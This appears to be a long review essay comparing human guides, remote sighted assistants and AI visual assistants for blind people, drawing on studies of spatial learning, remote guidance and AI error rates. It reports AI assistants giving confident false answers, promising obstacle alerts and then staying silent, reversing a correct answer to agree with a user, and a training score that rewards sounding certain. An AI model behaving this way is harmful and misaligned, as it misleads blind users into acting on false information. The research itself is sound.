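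Much of this rests on earlier writers who share Salisbury's outlook. Salisbury also cites a balance experiment in which people learned better when they attended to something further from their bodies, but balancing is very different from walking with a guide. The most detailed evidence is the case of one student, Diane, who lost her sight at about 60 and lived alone. She got about by taking people's arms and by following walls and the edges of lawns. In her building's car park, she would follow the wall towards a doorway. When she reached it, her cane swung into the gap, the traffic on the six-lane road outside became loud, and she felt the wind. Yet she often decided she still hadn't found the doorway and walked past it.

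Salisbury's explanation is that Diane had been wrong so often that she had learned to doubt herself. If so, a follower can have several good checks and still disregard them all, so having checks is not enough to keep her safe. But Diane's case is weak evidence against teaching guiding early, because she had devised her own methods to cope and most of the trouble Salisbury describes came from following walls.

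OIB-TAC's *Lesson 6*, written for people with visual impairments, says that people often learn to use a guide before they learn to use a cane or a guide dog. It presents guiding as one tool among several, which some people may need only at night or in dim light. Teaching guiding first makes practical sense, because someone who has just lost her sight may have a hospital appointment next week, long before she can get there with a cane. The lesson doesn't report any evidence about whether people who start this way go on to travel alone.

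The best-known reply to the charge of dependence came from the movement that favours Structured Discovery. In 1992, students at a training centre in Louisiana wrote to Kenneth Jernigan, a leader of the National Federation of the Blind, an American organisation of blind people. They had seen him take a sighted person's arm at the Federation's convention and asked why. One explained that students had to avoid guides "because we might want to use it more than the cane".

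In *The Nature of Independence*, a speech he first gave in 1993, Jernigan (2009) answered that he had taught cane travel, travelled alone all over the country, and took an arm when it was convenient. At the convention he was managing four hotels and talking to staff as he walked. He thought that refusing an arm in a crowded restaurant and stumbling after someone who kept calling "This way!" could be the opposite of independence. "What is better about following a voice than following an arm?" he asked. He saw canes, dogs and arms as means, and independence as the ability to choose among them. The National Federation of the Blind reprinted the speech in its magazine in May 2026.

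His question applies equally to someone who follows the voice of an AI assistant. She may like not having to ask a stranger, but being guided by a phone doesn't by itself make her more independent.

Jernigan took an arm partly so that he could hold a conversation, and Chamberlain expects a follower to lose track while talking. They can both be right, because Jernigan was among colleagues who would still be there at the end of the walk, and he had the skill to recover if they weren't. A student has neither advantage, and Jernigan said he would behave differently if he were one. So he and Salisbury disagree less than they seem to. Chamberlain, too, teaches by Structured Discovery and holds that the best independent travellers use a guide from time to time. It is still disputed whether beginners who learn guiding first are slower to become independent. To find out, researchers would have to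 randomly assign new students to start with guiding or with the cane and compare how the two groups travelled a year later. Neither Salisbury nor OIB-TAC offers such a trial.

### What people learn when someone leads them

Psychologists have tested whether people learn less about a place when someone else leads them through it. The results are mixed, partly because "active" exploration combines walking, choosing where to go, and paying attention out of necessity. A taxi passenger may do none of these, while someone holding a guide's arm walks but makes few of the choices.

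*Active and passive contributions to spatial learning* (Chrastil and Warren, 2011) reviews the research on each of these components separately. It concludes that bodily information from walking helps people learn distances and directions, and that attention to the relevant features helps them learn both routes and layouts. There was little evidence at the time that choosing the way made a difference. Chrastil and Warren's later work, summarised in *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation* (2022), found that choosing matters for one kind of knowledge, apparently which places connect to which.

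Being led may not make a single route harder to remember. The virtual-reality experiment *Motoric engagement, but not decision-making, during encoding influences route memory* (2024) compared people who chose their own way through virtual streets, people who steered themselves along a marked path, and people who watched a journey they could not control. The first two groups remembered the route better than those who only watched. Because a follower does her own walking, she is more like the people on the marked path, so Salisbury's word "passenger" doesn't fit her very well.

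In one experiment, blind people even found their way back more accurately after being guided than after walking alone. Shafique, Setti and colleagues (2024), in *How path integration abilities of blind people change in different exploration conditions*, tested 13 blind adults without canes in a room about five metres by six. Each was either led by an experimenter along a straight path of 3.5 metres or walked it alone towards a loudspeaker playing white noise, and then had to return to the start unaided. On average they stopped 54 centimetres from the start after being led and 79 centimetres from it after walking to the sound. On a triangular path, where they walked two sides and had to find the third, the errors were 61 and 95 centimetres. Nine blindfolded sighted people did about equally well either way.

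Shafique and colleagues suggest that locating the sound while remembering the path put a heavier load on memory. Similarly, Creem-Regehr, Barhorst-Cates and colleagues (2021) explain in *How can basic research on spatial cognition enhance the visual accessibility* that moving around with low vision takes attention that people also need for remembering places. People wearing goggles that simulated low vision remembered places better when they had a guide, and older adults benefited more.

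These findings seem to contradict Chamberlain's lesson, but the difference may depend on how followers use the attention that a guide frees. In the small room, participants could focus it on the path, which they knew they would have to retrace, whereas Chamberlain's instructor occupies it with conversation. The experiment also covered only a few metres, and walking towards a loudspeaker is not how a cane user normally explores, so it can't show that guided travellers learn a whole station better than independent ones.

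Being led seems to help less when people have to learn a layout. Giudice and Long describe experiments by Rieser and colleagues in the 1980s, in which a guide took participants from a starting point to several objects in a room. Blind participants could then walk accurately from the start to each object, but they were worse than blindfolded sighted people at walking directly between objects. Other studies have found no such difference, and training may explain much of it.

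In *Virtual environments for the transfer of navigation skills in the blind*, Connors, Chrastil and colleagues (2014) compared two ways for blind people to learn the layout of a real two-storey, 23-room building from a sound-based computer model. Fifteen people explored the model freely in a game, collecting jewels and avoiding monsters. Fourteen followed set routes through it with instructions from a sighted helper. Each person had 90 minutes. Both groups could then follow routes in the actual building that they hadn't been taught, but the game players were better at finding detours and shortcuts. Seven others played the game in a model of a different building and did not gain this ability, so practice with the software doesn't explain the result. The players may have done better because they chose their own way, tried more paths, or enjoyed it more.

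Spoken help doesn't have to prevent this kind of learning. In other studies that Giudice and Long describe, blind people wandered freely through a large building while an experimenter gave them messages such as "You are facing south, at a three-way intersection." Afterwards, they found their way as well as sighted people who had learned the building by looking. The messages described each junction, and the walkers chose which corridor to take. The experimenter knew where the walkers were, so the messages were correct.

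A follower can apply some of this by asking her guide to describe each junction before he turns. But none of these experiments included a guide who made mistakes, so they don't show how often a follower who knows the route or the layout would catch a mistake.

### What the cane and the ears cannot test

All these checks have a short range. Salisbury recommends a cane long enough to reach two steps ahead, which gives about a second's notice at an ordinary walking pace. Hearing reaches further and in every direction, but Giudice and Long point out that it is poor for judging distance and that most sounds don't last. Echoes work best for large things close by, such as walls and poles.

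A follower can use her cane, feet and hearing to check much of what her guide tells her. If he announces a step, her cane or foot will find it, and if he says they are coming out onto the street, she will hear traffic. But she can't use them to check many of the things people want sighted help with, such as the text on a departure board, the colour of a line on a map, or whether the man by the barrier is wearing a uniform. People also turn to AI visual assistants for this kind of information, so the follower's training gives her the least protection with the descriptions that are most useful to her.

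Asking another person is usually the best check on such claims. Mobility instructors teach students to point in the direction a passer-by has indicated, or to repeat the directions back. This catches misunderstandings between the student and the passer-by. But if the passer-by has misread a sign, he will confirm his mistake, and the student needs to ask someone else.

She can also look for something within reach that would be different if the guide were wrong. Suppose there are two doors side by side, and he says that the one on the left is the women's toilet. Finding a door on the left with her cane gives her no reason to believe him, because she would find one there even if he had mixed up the signs. She could check by touching a raised or braille sign, if there is one.

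## Remote human guides: a human voice without the arm

If the toilet doors have no braille and nobody nearby can help, the woman at the station can use remote sighted assistance. She points her phone's camera at the doors, and a sighted person elsewhere watches the video and talks to her. Be My Eyes connects her to a volunteer for free. Aira's trained staff, called agents, cost 40 to 60 dollars an hour in 2022, according to *Helping Helpers* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2022). Many blind people therefore asked volunteers about the colour of a dress but paid for an agent when more was at stake, as in an airport.

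A passer-by who offers his arm is human and physically present, while an AI visual assistant is neither. A remote guide is human but not present, so comparing remote guides with the AI helps to separate the effects of these two differences. If both have the same trouble, the cause is probably their absence, and a better model may not fix it. If the remote guide succeeds through the same phone where the AI fails, the cause is the model or how its makers have set it up.

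### The Łódź trials

*Remote mobility and navigation aid for the visually disabled* (Bujacz, Barański and colleagues, 2008) describes two sets of trials that engineers at the Technical University of Łódź in Poland ran with the same three blind men. Indoors, each man wore a webcam on his chest and a laptop in a backpack, and followed spoken instructions from an operator over Skype. The men walked 20–50% faster than they did unguided, and said contact with the operator gave them comfort and confidence. Contrary to their expectations, they also kept their orientation better with the remote guide than when they walked alone or with an ordinary human guide.

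Jernigan asked what was better about following a voice than an arm. The indoor trials by Bujacz and colleagues give only a hint of an answer, because the summary of them includes no figures for orientation. A person following a voice has to make each turn themselves, which may keep their attention on the route. But the blind people Shafique and colleagues tested found their way back better after someone had led them.

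The outdoor trials used two paths on the university campus, about 150 and 190 metres long, with stairs, bins, benches and lamp posts. A human guide first took each man along each path and explained it. The man then walked it eight times with his cane, alternating between walks with and without the operator's help. In 24 assisted walks, the men never got lost and had two dangerous collisions, in which a man nearly hit something with his body or almost fell. In 24 unassisted walks, they got lost 12 times and had 15 dangerous collisions. Practice can't explain the difference, because each unassisted walk came after an assisted one on the same path.

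The gain in speed is less convincing. Bujacz and colleagues report 15–20%, but their listed times for the two kinds of walk differ by only about 6% overall.

Three people are too few to show much. The oldest and most experienced man never got lost and had one dangerous collision in 16 walks, so the evidence that assistance made walking safer comes almost entirely from the other two. All three were between 25 and 45 and said that one guided walk was enough to learn each path. Someone older or newly blind might have much more trouble following an operator's directions.

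One man had both dangerous collisions that happened with assistance, and he blamed his own overconfidence. He may have meant that he relied on the operator to watch for obstacles, though Bujacz and colleagues don't say. A sighted experimenter stayed close to the men on every walk and prevented most of the dangerous collisions by warning or supporting them at the last moment. The operator could have warned them but could not have physically supported them.

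The men differed in how much description they wanted, but most preferred short announcements such as "park bench on your left" to precise steering instructions. The operator also found it useful to give them an edge to walk along, such as the left kerb. A man following a kerb can tell with his cane whether he is still on course, without waiting for the operator's next sentence, an advantage that Bujacz and colleagues don't mention.

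### What training improves and what the camera limits

Remote guides vary a good deal in skill. *Support Strategies for Remote Guides in Assisting People with Visual Impairments* (Kamikubo, Kato and colleagues, 2020) compared trained and untrained sighted people who guided visually impaired people indoors by audio and video. According to Kamikubo's project summary, both the guides and the people they guided rated the guides' performance. The researchers found that remote guides need skill in describing things, knowledge of the surroundings, and an awareness of navigation as something two people do together. They recommend preparing guides for this cooperation beforehand, giving them guidelines for descriptions, and finding ways to compensate for their unfamiliarity with the place.

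Training helps agents most with how they talk to users. *Helping Helpers* draws on this study and others to argue that trained agents give more robust help, which users prefer, but that a phone camera's limited view causes trouble for all agents. Lee, Yu and colleagues report in their review, *Opportunities for Human-AI Collaboration in Remote Sighted Assistance*, that even trained guides in Kamikubo's study found it hard to keep track of where the user was. They add that agents struggle to judge distances on a screen and to tell which way the user is facing. Some cameras in earlier trials covered about 50 degrees, while human vision covers up to 180. Agents find road crossings especially difficult, because a fast car can be outside the picture until it is very close.

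Lee and colleagues also interviewed 12 visually impaired users of these services, all of whom carried white canes. One said that agents sometimes didn't notice a staircase at her college because its steps were narrow and close together. They couldn't see far down a flight either, and she understood why they told her to have her cane with her at all times. Another woman and her agent spent about 20 minutes trying to get from one shop to another in a large mall, and both got lost in a department store. Agents who are stuck often look for a sighted person near the user, such as a uniformed employee, and ask that person to help.

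Delay is another problem. If the video arrives one second late, a traveller who walks two steps a second is already two steps ahead of where the agent sees her. She walks further in the time it takes the agent to notice a hazard and say "stop", and for her to hear it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation and Training Platform for Remote-Sighted Assistance*, treat video delay and users' departures from instructions as important obstacles to good guiding, and built a virtual world where agents can practise coping with them. The Łódź equipment played a warning sound when the connection got worse, so that the walker would know to be more careful. A traveller on an ordinary video call may not notice that the connection has got worse until the agent's replies come late.

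Engineers have tried to give the remote guide something like an arm. *Teleguidance-based remote navigation assistance for visually impaired and blind people* (Chaudary, Pohjolainen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a sighted caretaker watched video from a phone on the user's chest and sent directions by voice and through a vibrating cane grip. The eleven blind and visually impaired people who tried it were positive about it. The blind participants preferred two vibrating parts, one for left and one for right.

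The grip lets the caretaker signal a turn without talking over the traffic. But unlike the movement of a guide's arm, the vibration only conveys the caretaker's reading of the picture, so it will be wrong if the caretaker misreads it.

### Looking for a stain with an AI and with a volunteer

The most direct way to compare a human voice with an AI voice is to watch one person use both for the same job. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues did this for *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), filming a blind woman in Denmark, whom they call Laura, at home. She had spilled liquid on her bed and couldn't tell whether, or where, it had stained the blanket. She tried ChatGPT's voice mode with the camera on, then called a Be My Eyes volunteer.

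ChatGPT told Laura that the blanket looked clean, and at one point added, "i think you're good to go". She moved the phone, pushed clothes out of the way, asked "what about here?" and held the camera still for the answer. She did this four times and didn't find the stain. ChatGPT never suggested where to point the camera.

The volunteer saw no stain at first either, but she kept looking. When Laura's hand came into the picture, the volunteer told her to feel around, then to wait and back up a little. She had Laura touch the phone's camera and put her hand on the blanket directly beneath it, so that they both knew which place they meant. She then asked Laura to move her hand to the right, and said "right there". Laura scratched the blanket there, and the volunteer confirmed that the spot was under her fingers.

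Laura and the volunteer could correct each other. The volunteer corrected the camera's position, and if Laura had scratched the wrong spot, the volunteer would have seen the misunderstanding. Such exchanges seem to be common. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that remote assistants often ask users for context, and that users reply with feedback and hand gestures. Users also correct agents over longer periods. Lee and colleagues interviewed a woman who had made a map of her college with Aira's agents. It included written instructions for each route, and new agents could use it to get her onto the right path quickly.

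Rudaz and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's failure partly to limits on when it could speak. It answered after Laura had spoken, but it couldn't start speaking when something appeared on camera or change a sentence halfway through when the view changed, both of which the volunteer did.

This example involves only one woman, one blanket and one version of an assistant, and Laura may have made the volunteer's job easier by clearing the clothes away first. Makers can also change some of the assistant's behaviour, and prompts to pan or step back, like those in Google's Guided Vision, might have helped Laura find the stain.

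### Hesitation, accountability and shared risk

The volunteer also broke off sentences and restarted them as the picture changed, so Laura could hear her change her mind. A listener can treat a pause or a "wait" as a reason to hold still. It is an unreliable sign, since some people sound sure when they are wrong, but noticing it takes no effort. ChatGPT said "you're good to go" faster than the rest of its answer and with a falling tone, as a person does when a matter is settled, but that tone was not evidence that the blanket was clean.

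Some services hold remote guides more accountable than others. Aira can retrain an agent who makes mistakes, but Laura didn't know who her volunteer was, and the volunteer could have ended the call without ever learning of an error. A human guide also may not know what matters to a blind walker. Be My Eyes doesn't require mobility training, and *Helping Helpers* cites research in which its volunteers' directions were too imprecise for navigation, which undermined users' safety and confidence. Still, even an untrained volunteer has walked down stairs and knows why a missing step is more urgent than the colour of the wall.

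No remote guide shares the traveller's physical risk. If the passer-by at the station overlooks a hole in the floor, he may well fall into it before the woman does. This gives him a reason to be careful, though a conscientious agent on another continent may be just as careful. More importantly, his body tests the floor ahead of her, even if he is distracted or not very bright. Even a careful agent can't do this, because the agent isn't there to walk ahead of her.

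### Services with both an AI and a human helper

As of late 2026, Be My Eyes and Meta's glasses both offer an AI and a volunteer, and let the user decide when to bring in the volunteer. Some of the people Xie and colleagues interviewed did so to check details that Be My AI might have made up.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the user has to suspect a mistake before she calls anyone. Laura went on to call a volunteer because she remembered spilling the liquid. If she had only wanted to know whether her bed was clean before visitors came, she would probably have accepted "you're good to go." An assistant could hand over to a human whenever it was unsure, but it wouldn't do so when it was confidently wrong. An agent who watched all the time might catch those mistakes too, but someone would have to pay the agent by the hour.

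A volunteer can check the model's interpretation of a picture because the volunteer interprets it separately. But if they both look through the same camera, neither can report what is outside its view. The user should therefore move the phone or describe what she can feel, as Laura did, before she takes a second "no" as confirmation.

Software can also support the human guide. For *Helping Helpers*, researchers scanned their laboratory in advance to make a three-dimensional map that showed remote guides the user's position, room numbers and distances. Thirteen untrained sighted people guided someone through the space faster and with less mental effort when they had the map. The person they guided was a sighted confederate of the researchers with a blindfold and a cane, so the result may not carry over to blind travellers, let alone to a station nobody has scanned. But it shows that software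 can reduce one problem of guiding remotely, uncertainty about where the user is, while a person still does the talking.

### Which problems a better model could solve

A remote human guide shares several of the AI assistant's shortcomings. Neither can reach the kerb before the traveller does, and both depend on where she points the camera. Better equipment can reduce some of these problems. The Łódź engineers fitted a fish-eye lens for their outdoor trials, and a model that runs on the phone wouldn't have to send video anywhere, so it could in principle warn her sooner than a remote human.

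ChatGPT didn't ask for a better view, stayed silent until Laura spoke, and said "good to go" without justification. These failures came from the model and from the way the product took turns in conversation, not from its physical absence, since the volunteer wasn't there either. Developers can work on all three without giving the assistant a body.

However, Rudaz and colleagues point out that an assistant which speaks without being asked decides what deserves the user's attention. Few people would object to a warning about an approaching car, but they would need a way to stop the assistant from commenting on shop windows.

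The woman at the station can sensibly ask a remote volunteer which toilet door is which, because the volunteer can read a sign as well from home as from the concourse. At the platform edge, she needs her cane as much with the volunteer as with the AI.

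## What AI visual assistants get wrong, and how often

The woman at the station could also ask an AI visual assistant which door is the women's toilet. It may misread the sign, read it correctly but attach it to the wrong door, or leave out a notice saying that the toilet is closed. Her chance of getting a wrong answer depends heavily on what she asks. In the most detailed study of everyday use, an assistant's opening descriptions rarely contained an invented detail, but about a quarter of its answers to further questions were wholly or partly false.

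### Kinds of error

Assistants sometimes describe things that aren't there, which researchers call hallucination. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* that ChatGPT told a blind woman looking for an umbrella that it was inside her bed, when the room had no bed. The Be My AI users Xie and colleagues interviewed also came across invented details, as well as wrong guesses about people's age or gender.

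An assistant may misread text by only one digit. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, a diary study from Cornell University, the AI gave participants a wrong seat number on a plane and wrong cooking times, and confused 100 mg with 200 mg when reading medicine doses. An assistant can also recognise an object but give the wrong location for it, as happened when one participant was trying to find a button on a car stereo.

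Omissions are harder to count, because someone has to decide what the description should have included. When Be My AI omitted whole sections of a restaurant menu, everything it did read out may have been correct.

A description can also be accurate when the camera takes the picture but out of date by the time the user acts on it. *Small yet Assistive* (Choudhary, Raj and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for blind users that runs entirely on a mid-range phone. The model takes about 27 seconds to describe one frame of video, and someone walking at an ordinary pace takes 54 steps in that time. The delay may be fine when the user wants a description of the room she is standing in, but it is too long to warn her of an approaching cyclist.

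Finally, an assistant may answer a question when the image doesn't contain the answer. One of Chang's participants asked how many calories were in a carton of juice. ChatGPT said that juice typically has 150 to 170 calories per serving and suggested checking the label. The cartons in the study were labeled 100 and 35 calories. The reply might have been reasonable for juice in general, but she had asked about the carton in front of the camera.

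### The Cornell diary study

The Cornell researchers gave an app to 20 people, 13 of them blind and seven with low vision. It worked much like Be My AI, but its first description of each photograph was a single sentence. Each person used it for two weeks between October and December 2024, and they wrote 551 diary entries, about two-thirds of them in homes. The app ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the results are for a model that was more than two years old by late 2026.

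The researchers compared the app's output with the photographs. Of the 550 first descriptions they scored, 505 (91.8%) contained no invented detail, 41 contained one, and four contained two or more. One of the worst described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

This score counts only false additions, so a description that didn't mention a step could still get full marks. The researchers also told the model to write a single sentence, so it could mention only what was most obvious in the picture.

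Follow-up questions were a harder test because the user chose the subject. Participants asked 626, and the researchers judged that the photographs contained enough evidence to answer 549 of them. The app responded to those 549 as follows.

| Response | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
| Wholly false | 79 | 14% |
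| Declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1% |
| Technical failure | 18 | 3% |

The app answered 468 of the 549 questions, and 122 of those answers were wholly or partly false. That is 22.2% of all the questions but 26% of the answers. The 26% figure is more relevant to someone deciding what to do with an answer.

Questions about text and graphics were the most common type. The app gave false information in response to 54 of these 156 questions (34.6%), or 46% of the 118 it answered. It declined to answer 28, and some others got no usable response. It did much better on visual features such as colour, answering 77% of those questions correctly. About 32% of its answers about location contained errors, but participants asked only about 20 such questions, so one more mistake would raise the figure by about five percentage points.

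The researchers suspect that training on human ratings partly explains the gap between descriptions and answers, because people tend to reward replies that seem helpful and dislike "I am unsure". That may be true, but the results for colour suggest that the subject of the question also matters. If follow-up questions were the whole problem, the app should have done badly on colour as well as text.

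On average, participants rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.13 for satisfaction. These ratings show how participants felt about the app, but participants couldn't always tell when it was wrong.

The error rates might be different for other users. Everyone in the study already had experience with this kind of app, and a beginner may take worse photographs. Each participant contributed between five and 62 entries. The researchers had told participants not to make critical decisions based only on the app, which may have affected what they asked it.

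Even so, the first descriptions were a clear improvement on older technology. An earlier diary study by the same group used a captioning model from before large language models, and only 32% of 316 descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. The two studies scored accuracy differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Live video with ChatGPT

Chang and colleagues studied the live video mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in December 2024. Six blind people and two with low vision used it for two hours each on tasks such as sorting spray bottles by scent, finding an umbrella in a room, and locating the stairs or lift. Two researchers accompanied them and stepped in when needed for safety.

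ChatGPT worked well when the object was still and clearly in view. One man held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, and ChatGPT correctly picked the 70% bar. When glare hid a label, it told another man to tilt the bar away from the light, then read him the label. One woman with some remaining sight couldn't make out the glass doors at the entrance, so ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she got there while also listening for people coming in.

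Its directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, but there wasn't one, and the camera was pointing forwards. It told another that the lift should be behind the wooden door she was facing. When she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It also lost track of where people had been. It told one woman to turn round and go back when she had already turned round.

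ChatGPT also failed to give alerts it had agreed to give. A man asked it to tell him when the main label of a spice bottle came into view as he rotated it. It agreed, but gave no alert while he turned the bottle all the way round. Others asked it to report obstacles or signs as they walked, and it failed to do that too. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it.

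An assistant that says it will warn of obstacles and then fails to do so is more dangerous than one that never offers warnings. A traveller who believes that ChatGPT will warn her will take its silence to mean that the way is clear. She can learn about the floor from the steady movement of a guide's arm, but not from ChatGPT's silence.

ChatGPT also changed correct answers when users suggested wrong ones. A woman held two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, which ChatGPT identified correctly. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer and then stated that "peppermint citrus" was on the label. Unlike the changed price of the dog bed, this was clearly a case of agreeing with the user, because the researchers had supplied the bottles and knew the first answer was right.

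The study by Chang and colleagues shows what can go wrong with live video, but not how often it does in daily life. They didn't calculate an error rate, and eight people doing set tasks would have been too few for a reliable one.

### Answers without enough evidence

An assistant that can't see a label clearly could decline to say what is on it, which researchers call abstention. To test for it, they need questions that no one could answer from the picture.

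In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models that anyone can download. They first surveyed 106 people about the problems they had with AI assistance, and inaccuracy was a major complaint. They then wrote 882 questions about 98 videos filmed by blind and low-vision people. Some questions asked about objects' colour, shape or number, some about their position, and some about things that were not in the video.

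Seven of the models could accept video. The best score was 78% on questions about colour, shape and number, and 64% on questions about position. Scores ranged from 8% to 18% on questions that couldn't be answered from the video, because the models nearly always gave a definite answer. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, though the video didn't show enough to tell.

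Instructing the models to admit uncertainty didn't solve this. Some improved only a little, while others began refusing questions they could have answered. A model that always said "I can't tell" would be right on every unanswerable question but useless, so developers have to measure both how often a model answers unanswerable questions and how often it refuses answerable ones.

The same models were worse at recognising equipment that blind people use, such as a braille display, than at recognising ordinary household objects. The researchers tested eight models on pictures of braille, and only one could read it to any useful extent.

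Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers" (*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, 2026). The video test supports only part of his remark. It showed that these models answered when they should have declined, but it scored whether answers were right, not how confident they sounded.

When the Cornell app refused to read text, it was usually because it treated the content as sensitive. It refused to read one participant's envelope, yet read another's letter aloud, including details of his salary. When text was illegible, it tended to guess. Users therefore couldn't judge whether a picture was clear by whether the app answered. The study's 22.2% excludes the 77 questions that the researchers judged unanswerable, where any definite answer would have been a guess.

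Developers can make this worse in training. Choudhary and colleagues used a scoring system that deducts points for phrases such as "appears to be" or "I cannot", which they list under hallucination. It adds points for words such as "left" and "ahead", but the stated criterion doesn't require the direction to be correct. A model trained this way may learn to sound more certain without becoming more accurate. By contrast, one of the Cornell participants wanted the app to tell users when an answer was uncertain and then give its best guess.

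### What tests from 2026 add

Newer models do better on blind people's footage, at least when someone asks them a question. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 hours of video, 94% of it from visually impaired people, who often film from odd angles or with a hand partly over the lens. On questions about the videos, GPT-4o scored 56.6 out of 100, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8, and GPT-5 62.9. The GPT-4o version tested appears to be the one in the Cornell app. GPT-5 also scored higher than GPT-4o at guiding someone through a task step by step, by 51.7 to 43.5.

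Unprompted warnings improved much less, from 19.2 for GPT-4o to 21.9 for GPT-5. The test scored both the correctness and the timing of what models said about hazards and landmarks such as stairs, obstacles and crossings, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it missed 78% of hazards. Liu and colleagues had to query GPT-5 frame by frame, because it couldn't watch a video and decide when to speak. The three live-video models they tested did far worse, scoring between 0.2 and 3.1, though another assistant designed for live use might do better than GPT-5.

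GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be careful with such grades. It tested whether AI models could identify the kind of error when a single one was planted in a good answer to a question from a visually impaired person, or to a similar question. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.6% of the time, even with two guesses. It had particular trouble spotting missing evidence, so a test that relies on an AI grader may undercount omissions. When GPT-5.4 had to choose between its own answer and the reference answer, it chose its own in 94.2% of cases.

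Grading in VIABench was probably easier, since GPT-5 could compare each response with a correct answer. But GPT-5's four-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is small enough that bias in the grading could explain it.

The most recent figures on questions about position come from *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested small, downloadable models on 1,091 questions about blind people's videos. Before special training, the best of 12 models correctly answered 54% of all questions and 38% of those beginning with "where". After it was trained on answers rewritten to suit blind users, those figures rose to 67% and 50%.

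Li and colleagues also tested their trained models without any video, and the models still answered between 27% and 31% of the questions correctly. They could only have done this by guessing likely answers from the wording of the questions. Some of the correct answers in any such test may therefore be guesses, and a blind user cannot tell these from answers based on the picture.

In one of the examples that every model got wrong, the exit's direction changed because the person filming had turned. So after any turn, the woman at the station should work out the exit's new position herself, as she would on a guide's arm, or ask again.

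These results are a poor guide to exactly how accurate a late-2026 assistant is. The newest models tested in VIABench date from 2025, and Li and colleagues tested much smaller models than the leading companies offer. Current assistants probably read and describe clear pictures better than the Cornell app did. But these tests don't measure how often Guided Vision or the current Be My AI gives a false answer in daily use, or how often the newest models abstain when they should. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026) calls the robustness of such models for high-stakes assistance "largely unverified".

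### Compared with a human describer

People also misread signs and overlook stairs, so an assistant's error rate is more informative when compared with a human helper's. But neither *VIABench* nor the Cornell study had human helpers answer the same questions.

The Cornell researchers cite some earlier research that found AI captions are often as good as captions people write. Their own results for first descriptions fit this finding, but it is little evidence of how well AI answers follow-up questions, where the Cornell app made most of its mistakes.

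*EgoEverything* (2026) comes closer to comparing people and AI directly. Twelve people answered multiple-choice questions about first-person video and got 83.5% right on average, while the best model, a version of Gemini, got 63.1%. So the people were wrong about one time in six, even with the possible answers in front of them. But the videos didn't come from blind people, and the Gemini model appears to have been an old one.

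*Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) compared records from several AI systems and a human assistant without telling the raters which was which. This was a sensible precaution, but the study had only four participants. Laura's search for the stain was a single case.

None of these adequately compares AI and human describers on the same images from blind people. To do that, researchers would need to give the same photographs and questions to volunteers, trained agents and a current assistant, and count refusals as well as mistakes. They would also need to test live video separately, because a helper on a call can ask for a better view, while someone given only a photograph has to guess or decline.

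## Why a wrong description is hard to notice

If an assistant mixes up the two toilet doors at a station, a raised sign will show a blind woman the mistake, but without one she may walk into the men's toilet. To judge how much trouble to expect, she therefore needs to know both how often the assistant is wrong and how often she will notice its mistakes before acting on them.

### The argument for relying less on an AI

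The comparison between a guide and an AI visual assistant seems to fail here, for the following reasons:

1. Relying on a source is safe to the extent that its errors show before they do harm.
2. A guide's errors often show. His body meets the step first, he hesitates, or the follower's cane disagrees with him.
3. An AI's errors often don't show. It has no body on the step, and it words a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.
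4. So the amount of reliance that suits a guide is too much for an AI.

Washington State School for the Blind's *Sighted Guide Technique* (2021) supports the premise about guides by describing the guide as a buffer.

Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter draw much the same contrast in *More Than Just Access* (2026), after interviewing 19 blind and low-vision people who use generative AI. They write that when a relative misreads a label, the error is "usually visible, correctable, and socially accountable", because the relative may sound unsure and can look again. An AI may state the same error as confidently as a correct answer. The interviews were about using AI, and the researchers didn't count relatives' mistakes, so they did not test their plausible assumption that people's errors usually show.

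The opening premise also leaves out that hidden errors matter less when they are rare. A blind person who reads the braille name on a medicine box can't detect a misprint, but misprints are so rare that she can sensibly take the tablets.

A blind listener's chance of acting on a false statement is the chance that the statement is false multiplied by the share of false statements she fails to notice in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guide and an AI are each wrong five times in 100, and that she notices nine in ten of the guide's errors but only half of the AI's. For every 1,000 statements each makes, she will act on five false ones from the guide and 25 from the AI. The AI would have to be wrong only once in 100 times to be as safe as the guide. An AI whose errors are harder to notice is therefore riskier than a guide of similar accuracy, but a sufficiently accurate AI could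 be as safe or safer.

### How many errors people catch

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured how many errors people notice. They sent 12 blind and low-vision people 15 grocery items and a phone with an app to identify the items at home. Each participant picked up an item, photographed it, heard a name such as "Diet Coke", and said whether the name was right and how certain they were. They went through all the items twice, for 30 trials each.

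The app was right 76% of the time. Participants noticed about half of its errors (51% on the first attempt and 46% on the second, not a significant difference). On average, they accepted a wrong name in 3.67 of the 30 trials, or about 12%. Checking helped, since about one in seven of the names they accepted was wrong, compared with about one in four of all the names the app gave.

Participants' confidence was little help in spotting errors. They felt certain or very certain in 90% of the trials where they accepted a right name and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the 12 said afterwards that spotting errors hadn't been difficult.

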